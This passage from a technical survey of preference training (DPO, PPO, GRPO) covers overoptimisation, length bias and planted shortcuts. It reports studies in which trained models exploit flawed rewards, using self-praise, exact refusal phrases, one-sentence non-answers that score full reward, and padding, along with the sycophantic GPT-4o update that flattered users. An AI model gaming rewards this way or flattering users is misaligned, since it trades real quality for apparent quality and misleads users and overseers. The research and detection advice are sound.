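Later work gives another reason why making one response less likely can concentrate probability. An update that lowers a rejected token's score also raises the scores of the other tokens at that position, each in proportion to its current probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the third is rejected. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 83%, 14% and 2%. The second token has become less likely even though it wasn't labeled. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect, which lowers the probability of every response except the most likely one.

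Squeezing can occur without the chosen response becoming less likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on company-filing tasks with a length-normalised DPO loss and a supervised term. The likelihood of the chosen responses stayed about the same, and over 96% of the margin between chosen and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. The effect on accuracy varied widely across three tasks.

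| Task | In the preference data? | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | No | −0.6 points |
| Writing a tool call | Yes | −3.5 points |
| Replying with one of five category labels | No | −30 points |

Most of the training pairs favoured long analytical answers, so the bare category label was furthest from what they rewarded. Yuan suggests this as an explanation but did not measure it or run a version without the supervised term. The experiment does show that a model can lose other abilities even when the chosen response stays stable.

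The size of the damage varies with the model and the settings. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), DPO on Mistral-7B averaged 24.3% across six benchmarks, and a correction that preserves the chosen response raised this to 36.4%. SimPO and several other losses scored about 36% without the correction. DPO scored 22.7% on one multiple-choice science benchmark, roughly what guessing would give, so this run had collapsed. But in Li's runs on school maths, a smaller learning problem, the average score on three general benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the model's average before this training.

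Contrastive training may be especially likely to fail on maths and reasoning questions. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found DPO harmful for these tasks, and that only a few responses to such questions are correct. If training makes a correct answer less probable, the lost probability is therefore likely to go to a wrong one.

Lowering the probability of rejected responses also has benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the part of the DPO update that raises chosen responses from the part that lowers rejected ones. The lowering part had no clear effect on familiar data, but later in training it shaped behaviour on unfamiliar data. This may help explain why DPO can generalise better than supervised fine-tuning, so removing the lowering part entirely could weaken generalisation.

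Developers need to plot the chosen and rejected implicit rewards separately to detect displacement, because it doesn't show in the margin between them. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, gives a typical example. The chosen reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. The margin looked excellent throughout and reached about 27. The chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference policy, but training had been reducing that gain for much of the run.

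### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, overoptimisation happens when the policy exploits errors in the reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts on about 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC; SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1. Each method was run with seven values of β to vary the divergence budget, which is how far the policy could move from the reference policy. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

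For all three losses, quality rose as the model diverged from its reference policy, then declined. With loose divergence budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models were usually at their best after a quarter of an epoch, and got worse as training continued and divergence grew. The smallest model diverged furthest and declined almost at once. Models trained with IPO declined least, and the largest of them showed little decline.

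The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

win rate ≈ d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the model and method, and the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula fitted much better than a quadratic in the divergence itself, but only about as well as a quadratic in d. The results therefore support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this exact formula.

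Quality followed the same curve when the researchers plotted it against the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability. Some fall is expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so its output resembles them. The average of log(π / π_ref) over the reference policy's output is never positive, and it falls as the policy moves away from the reference. A modest decline therefore accompanies useful learning, but it is a reason to stop training if it becomes steep.

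For a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. Curci and colleagues also found the usual training statistics to be poor guides with single-generator data. A developer therefore has to sample responses at several checkpoints and judge them, ideally measuring the divergence as well.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the preference data equally well. If the dataset contains one label preferring response A to B and another preferring B to A, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the policy as in the reference model. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a policy that produces each 50% of the time has the same loss as one that produces each 0.1% of the time, regardless of what the second policy produces the other 99.8%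 of the time. In a small artificial task with a single preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The amounts varied between repeated runs, as expected if the loss doesn't determine a single best policy.

The researchers also measured how much of the variation in a model's implicit reward could be explained by the length of its responses. Length explained more of it in smaller models and under tighter divergence budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to diverge from the reference policy, relies on simple features first. But part of this correlation may appear even if training never rewarded length. A policy tends to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference policy does, so the total log-ratio of its own responses tends to grow with their length. A length penalty changed the relation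 between divergence and quality but did not stop the decline in quality, so length was not the only feature the models overoptimised.

These results are from 2024, on models that are now small and old. Later studies support the warning about DPO but give less reason to expect that changing the loss will fix the problem. In Li's comparison, IPO beat DPO by about 3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trailed it by 2.5 points at 7 billion. Yuan adds that damage can occur early in training, with most of the decline on the category-label task coming as the margin grew from 1 to 3, before it reached its final value of about 7. The margin was also an unreliable measure, since the same trained model gave about 7 at the reduced numerical precision used in training and about 3 at higher precision.

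### Planted shortcuts

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious features in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. None of the experiments above controlled which spurious features the data contained. They compared DPO and KTO with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. Across nine datasets, they trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

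Some shortcuts added an irrelevant feature, such as a date or a particular word, to the chosen response. Others narrowed the data, for example by making every correct answer a number from 1 to 5. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test questions at 10% and then 90% contamination.

| Task and shortcut | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, particular words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
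| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Document questions, particular words | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Document questions, dates | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Document questions, answer late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Document questions, always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

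On two other instruction tasks, supervised fine-tuning scored zero at both levels and KTO scored below 1%. DPO scored about 4% on one and 12% to 13% on the other.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every task. DPO and KTO did better on maths, while supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about documents. DPO's scores were the most stable, changing by 3 points or less on every task. Supervised fine-tuning degraded most when nearly all the chosen answers were "no answer", because copying them teaches the model to stop answering.

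DPO's stability may partly reflect less training and a lower learning rate. DPO ran for one epoch, while the supervised runs used three epochs and a learning rate nearly seven times as high. If DPO barely changed the models, they would have learned little from it, whether useful or spurious. Comparing each result with the untrained model's accuracy would help to distinguish robustness from a lack of learning.

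The tests also measured accuracy rather than reliance on the shortcut, and a model that adds a needless date to every answer can still be right. In the hotel experiment by Moya and colleagues, DPO's reliance became obvious only when the irrelevant attributes stopped correlating with quality. Counting how often the planted feature appears in the model's responses before and after training would measure reliance more directly.

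## Training with PPO and how it fails

PPO trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates long answers, PPO will tend to make answers longer, and they can become much longer than any in the preference data.

### One PPO iteration

PPO keeps four networks in memory. It trains the policy and the value network, which predicts how much reward a response will earn given the text so far, while the reward model and the reference policy stay fixed. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) say in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that coordinating all four makes PPO hard to run and scale.

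Suppose the policy answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra." The response has three tokens: the word, the full stop and an end marker. With β = 0.05, one iteration runs as follows.

1. The policy writes the response, and the training code records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model reads the whole response and gives it a score, here 2.0.
3. The code subtracts β × log(π / π_ref) at each token, which lowers the reward wherever the policy gives a token a higher probability than the reference policy does.
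4. The code estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the response turned out than the value network had predicted just before that token.
5. The optimiser makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, within a limit.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the reward for the whole response after step 3 as r(x, y) − β log(π / π_ref). The shared objective is the average of this reward over many responses. The table shows steps 3 and 4 for this response, with invented predictions from the value network.

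| Token | log(π / π_ref) | Reward after penalty | Prediction before token | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.4 | −0.02 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Full stop | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| End marker | 1.0 | 1.95 | 1.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The surprise at a token is its reward plus the change in the value network's prediction. For "Canberra" that is −0.02 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.18. The advantage adds a discounted share of what happened afterwards:

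advantage = surprise + λ × advantage of the next token

Generalised advantage estimation lets developers set λ between 0 and 1, and the table uses 0.95. At λ = 1, the advantage depends on the reward the response received, which varies a lot from sample to sample. At λ = 0, it depends only on the value network's next prediction, which varies less but may be wrong.

For the update, let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

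min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose "Canberra" had a probability of 0.5 when the policy wrote it, and ε is 0.2. Its advantage is positive, so the update raises its probability, but the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 0.6. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective stops growing once the probability has fallen by 20%.

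This limit applies to a single batch. The next batch starts from the updated policy, so a rare token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends up about six times as likely. Only the divergence penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### The settings that matter most

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and published their settings in full (*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, 2024).

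| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.05 | The cost of moving away from the reference policy |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | The size of each update |
| Clipping limit, ε | 0.2 | How far one batch can move a token's probability |
| Updates per batch | 4 | How long PPO reuses responses before sampling again |
| λ | 0.95 | How far advantages rely on actual rewards |
| Batch size | 512 | How many responses each batch contains |
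| Total responses | 1,000,000 | How long the optimisation lasts |

According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), PPO's stability depends critically on β. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that constraints on the policy mattered most.

Smaller details can also break a run. Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it changes token probabilities from one calculation to the next and would make the ratio ρ differ from 1 before any update. They also limited the policy to 53 tokens and gave a reward of −1 to any summary without an end marker. The reward model had learned to score only complete summaries, so its score for an unfinished one would have been meaningless. The rule also kept the policy from raising its reward by writing ever longer summaries.

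### How optimisation magnifies a reward error

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this modest error corresponds to annotators picking the longer answer 62% of the time.

A reward difference between two answers multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(difference / β), according to the formula for the optimal policy. The last column of the table assumes that the reference policy gives the two answers equally often.

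| β | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | Share of longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 99.995% |

At the β that Huang and colleagues used, a slight bias in the labels becomes a near-certainty in the ideal policy. Training stops before it reaches that policy, but it moves the model in that direction.

DPO does not prevent this effect. If its implicit reward contains the same error, its policy tilts by the same amount, because the implicit reward is β times the policy's log-ratio. If the longer answer leads by 0.5 in implicit reward at β = 0.1, the policy has already multiplied its odds over the shorter answer by 148. However, the implicit reward and the separately trained reward model may contain different errors. When Huang and colleagues trained both on the same pairs in the same order, the implicit reward was less accurate on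 held-out pairs at all three model sizes.

Unlike offline DPO, PPO searches for high-reward answers by sampling from the policy and scoring the samples. Suppose the preference data contain answers of up to 200 words, and the reward model has learned that longer is better. Some of the policy's samples will run to 220 words and score well, so the update makes such answers more common. The next batch includes some of 240 words, which the reward model also scores, although no annotator compared answers of that length. Offline DPO can also drift towards responses outside its data, but it never scores them, so it has no reward to follow there.

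### Learned reward can rise while quality falls

Finding when this search starts to do harm requires measuring true quality many times during training, which would be expensive with human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these labels, then used PPO to optimise a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model.

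The learned reward kept climbing, while the true score rose and then fell, following the curve d × (a − b log d), where d is again the square root of the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the same curve to DPO.

Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. In an invented example where a is 1, if b is 0.4, the true score peaks at 1.8, at a divergence of 20. If b is 0.3, it peaks at 3.1, at a divergence of 106. So a moderately better reward model can allow much more optimisation before quality falls.

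More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy started with a higher true score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Most of these runs had no divergence penalty. Adding one did not change the true score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, so it affected quality much as ending training early would. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's other settings.

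Gao and colleagues also considered why the true score falls. Random noise in the reward model is not enough to explain it. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response whose learned reward is 2 points above average then has an expected true reward 1 point above average. The noise halves the apparent gain, but the true score still rises.

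They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher, however long they get. In similar experiments, they had seen optimised policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better.

The study's stand-in for human judgment limits what the results can show. It was a network of the same family as the learned reward models, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. The study also leaves out annotators' errors. If annotators had rewarded padding, padding would have raised the "true" score as well.

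Huang and colleagues saw a clear case of overoptimisation with PPO and human preference data. Two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached divergences of about 50 and 85, so the penalty at β = 0.05 subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards. Even after this deduction, their rewards were higher than those of the other runs of that size. But the two policies had learned to run words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

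The reward models with 1 billion parameters showed signs of trouble before PPO began, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. The judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

### How much of PPO's gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much PPO relied on one spurious feature, the length of the response. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues with replies from a model that was prompted to write both good and bad ones.

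PPO made responses longer on all three datasets. To separate the effect of length, the researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. The average gain within bands, divided by the overall gain, is the share of the gain that length does not explain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 56% | 60% | 63% |
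| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, length alone predicted the preference label only slightly better than chance, so an audit of the data would have found only a mild imbalance. The reward model had a much stronger length bias, with a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt. Length accounted for nearly all of the reward gain.

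Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. The models' confidence stayed low on most training pairs, and their confident predictions usually favoured the longer response, even when the shorter one was labelled as better.

The 2% figure is less reliable than it appears because PPO made WebGPT answers so much longer that few length bands contained responses from both before and after training. A run with a higher divergence penalty had more overlap, and its share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to gain by lengthening them.

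The last row of the table comes from PPO runs in which the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a target length and ignored their content. A simulated panel of judges found the resulting policies about as good as those trained with the learned reward models.

The judges probably considered more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the divergence penalty also made length-only training do worse on all three datasets. The researchers suggest that the penalty favours useful detail over repetitive padding because padding moves the policy further from the reference.

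Changing PPO's settings only partly helped. Tripling the penalty weight reduced the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges then preferred the standard PPO model 55% of the time. The same change barely affected length on the other two datasets. Explicit length penalties and rules that ignored long responses often stopped the reward from improving at all.

### GRPO with a biased judge

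More recent experiments mostly use GRPO, which also searches for high-scoring responses. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each response against a written list of criteria, and its score is the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave such a judge a known bias so they could see when the policy began to exploit it.

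Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The training reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen irrelevant feature. The four features were certain words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. The researchers also recorded the judge's score separately, which let them compare it with the full reward.

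In six of the eight combinations, the full reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features in the first place.

The table shows the step at which the policy began to exploit each bias. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and is above 1 if responses with the feature were more likely than others to do the task well. The last column gives the test score, which is on IFBench, a separate instruction-following benchmark, for models trained on VerInstruct and on HealthBench itself for models trained on HealthBench.

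| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
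| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The policy generally picked up a bias sooner when the feature was correlated with good work. This resembles the correlation channel in Moya and colleagues' theory, in which reinforcing good responses also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. Self-praise appeared last on both datasets, yet it had the lowest benchmark scores, below those of the model before training (31.7 and 42.8).

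The policy's own abilities also limited the damage. After onset, most features spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format feature spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B could produce that format only 66% of the time even when prompted to.

A bonus of 0.5 is large, since the researchers counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success. However, policies found the biases in a similar order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The ordinary judge was also a language model with its own biases, so its score only approximates quality.

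### GRPO with a reward for each step

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. With the Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%.

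To find out how much of this gain came from style, they had a language model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average rewards were:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.246 |
| After GRPO | 0.641 |
| After GRPO, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% cannot reflect much better mathematics either, because nearly all the answers were still wrong. The problems may have been too hard for such a small model. A policy that almost never finds a correct solution has little to learn from except whatever else earns reward.

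The reward model was less robust to rewording than an earlier test suggested. In that test, rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. The smaller version used with GRPO may already have been more sensitive to style. GRPO may also have found phrasings that were rare in ordinary solutions, which a test on fixed text would miss.

A different reward model led to a simpler exploit. This model scored each step of a solution for mistakes, and the lowest score was the reward for the whole solution. Within 100 GRPO training steps, the policy answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no mistakes, so the reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero.

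### Whether the choice of algorithm changes the risk

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three relatives of PPO, but not PPO itself. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. DAPO modifies GRPO by setting separate upper and lower clipping limits. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on a task where they were supposed to answer safe questions and refuse dangerous ones. The reward was deliberately flawed, giving 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A much larger model then judged how many responses exploited this reward.

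| Algorithm | Share of responses exploiting the reward |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across model sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across model sizes |
| DAPO | 67% with 2 billion parameters, 49% with 4 billion, 46% with 8 billion |

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO was more resistant because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose one response out of eight contains the phrase and earns 5 points, while the others earn −1. Its advantage is 5 − (−1) = 6 under RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO. The GRPO advantage would still be about 2.6 if the phrase earned 50 points.

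This is weak evidence that GRPO is safer. The reward was highest for a policy that always refused, so an algorithm could look robust just by optimising slowly, and GRPO gained reward the most slowly. It might also learn more slowly from a sound reward. In other runs with less extreme rewards, checking answers against a reference cut exploitation from 43% to 26% in the smallest model and from 18% to 12% in the largest.

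### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The report does not name the algorithm, so the case is evidence about optimising user approval rather than about PPO in particular.

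The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for this problem. OpenAI says such trials use measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If people rate agreeable answers highly, a more agreeable model will do well on both the reward and the trial.

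### Warning signs

The most important warning sign is a learned reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls. That measure should not share the reward's likely biases, and accuracy against verified answers is the best choice where such answers exist. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a PPO run in which the developers tracked benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and treated a decline in any of them as a signal to stop. The final model lost little or nothing on those benchmarks.

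A benchmark with its own biases can miss problems like self-praise. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a language model as judge, while the policy trained without the added bias scored 8.5.

Several other signs are worth checking during training:

- Responses get longer as the reward rises. Comparing rewards among responses of similar length shows how much of the gain remains.
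- The policy moves unusually far from the reference. Zheng and colleagues found divergence, response length and perplexity (how uncertain the policy is about each next token) more informative about stability than the reward or the loss.
- Many responses share a phrase, a template or an odd habit such as missing spaces. Reading samples from early and late in training side by side makes this easier to see. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an automated agent that made such comparisons detected the exploitation in all six runs, while monitors that examined one step at a time missed three.
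- Rewording a response lowers its reward. This test is most useful on the trained policy's own responses.
- Failures are concentrated among the responses whose reward improved. Yao and colleagues compare the failure rate in this group with the overall rate. If it is higher, training is probably rewarding new failures instead of just leaving old ones uncorrected.

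## Choosing between a fixed dataset and fresh responses

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by whether they train on new responses from the current policy and whether they actively lower the probability of poor responses. The aim is to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the responses' source. The table follows this classification and adds online DPO.

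| Method | Trains on new responses | Lowers poor responses |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred responses in a dataset | No | No |
| Repeatedly imitating the policy's own best responses | Yes | No |
| DPO and IPO | No | Yes |
| Online DPO | Yes | Yes |
| PPO | Yes | Yes |

Tajwar and colleagues found that each property improved results and that the benefits were complementary. New responses helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When that policy often gave good responses, imitating the preferred ones could be enough.

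Comparing DPO with online DPO isolates the effect of using fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset, and comparing online DPO with PPO or GRPO nearly isolates the effect of the loss.

### Online and semi-online DPO

Online DPO repeats three steps.

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, a language model or an answer checker judges them. The training code takes a better response as chosen and a worse one as rejected.
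3. The code updates the policy with the DPO loss, and the updated policy writes the next batch.

According to Winata and colleagues, the procedure also works with the losses of IPO and SLiC.

Generating new responses before every update is slow. Semi-online DPO reduces the delay by using two copies of the policy, one that is trained and one that generates responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, copy the trained weights to the generating model every s updates. Setting s = 1 gives online DPO, and never copying the weights after the start gives offline DPO. At s = 100, the generating model can produce the responses for 100 updates in parallel, but the last of those updates use responses from a policy that is about 100 updates old.

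### Why coverage matters

Suppose the model that supplied the data gives a response with probability 0.001, and the trained policy gives it with probability 0.5. The ratio of these probabilities is 500, so the data cover this response poorly. Suppose also that the learned reward is 2 points too high for this response and correct for all others. The average squared error is then only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 on the data, but 0.5 × 2² = 2 on the policy's own responses.

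Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this ratio to compare the two methods. They assume that the data come from the reference policy, and define two conditions:

- Global coverage: for every possible policy and every response, the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is at most some number C.
- Local coverage: the ratio is at most C for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

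Global coverage is a very strong condition. It applies to every policy, including one that always gives the same response, so the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. A 100-token response with a typical token probability of 0.4 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, so C would have to be roughly 10⁴⁰.

If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data, both methods fall short of the best achievable objective by at most a multiple of C × √ε. C comes from global coverage for DPO and from local coverage for RLHF, where it is never larger and can be much smaller.

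Song and colleagues also prove that DPO can fail without global coverage even when its implicit reward is almost correct on the data. As in the earlier three-response example, DPO can move probability to responses outside the data. Suppose the reference policy produces only responses A and B, and DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both. At β = 0.1, each response then has e⁻¹, or 37%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 63% must go to responses outside the data. An error of 0.01 would still move about 10%. Neither error changes the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

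RLHF applies its divergence penalty to the policy's own responses, so it would penalise this shift. Its optimal policy must score at least as high on the shared objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference can gain at most 2R in reward, so the divergence can be at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 20. DPO's implicit reward is unbounded because a log-ratio can grow indefinitely.

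The argument depends on the reward model giving bounded scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model gave an uncovered response an arbitrarily high score. They consider this unrealistic because developers usually clip or normalise rewards.

Even with bounded scores, the guarantee is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy allows a ratio of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The theory is a reason to expect RLHF to be more robust, but it does not predict by how much.

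### Adding fresh responses without new labels

Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, tests how much of the problem comes from the policy's uncontrolled drift from the reference model. Each update applies the DPO loss to pairs from the dataset and penalises the policy's divergence from the reference, which is estimated by sampling new responses from the policy. These responses need no labels, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor a value network.

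They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama-3-8B model trained with HyPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. But HyPO's summaries still did worse than PPO's had in earlier work. Controlling drift therefore seems to explain only part of PPO's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

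Training can sometimes make the best response more likely even if the dataset doesn't contain it. Suppose accuracy and brevity are each worth 1 point, and the reference policy produces all four combinations equally often. The dataset compares every combination except the accurate and brief one. If the policy scores a response by adding up the values of its features, these comparisons are enough to learn the value of both qualities. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the unseen response 53% of the time, up from 25%. The three responses in the data fall from 25% each to 20%, 20% and 7%.

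Song and colleagues prove a general version of this result for log-linear policies, showing that DPO can improve a policy while lowering the probability of both responses in every training pair. The same arithmetic applies to spurious features. If annotators reward bold text and headings separately, the policy will favour responses with both, even if no training response combined them.

### Early tests of online training

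In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the policy write two responses before each update and had a language model choose between them. Human judges preferred the online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC to the offline versions about 66% of the time on average. In several tasks, they also preferred this method to RLHF with a separate reward model.

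Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated why online training did better. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so that the main difference was the source of the responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgment when they labelled the original response pairs and evaluated the final policies. Offline training used these pairs directly, while online training used a smaller preference model fitted to them. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

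At the same divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers had tuned the settings only for the offline version. The researchers then tested five explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more responses | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
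| The dataset's responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from a strong online-trained policy | Slightly better than the starting model |
| Policies rank responses less accurately than preference models do | Compare offline policies' ranking accuracy with their win rates | Little correlation |
| The contrastive loss causes the gap | Imitate the preferred response instead | A gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
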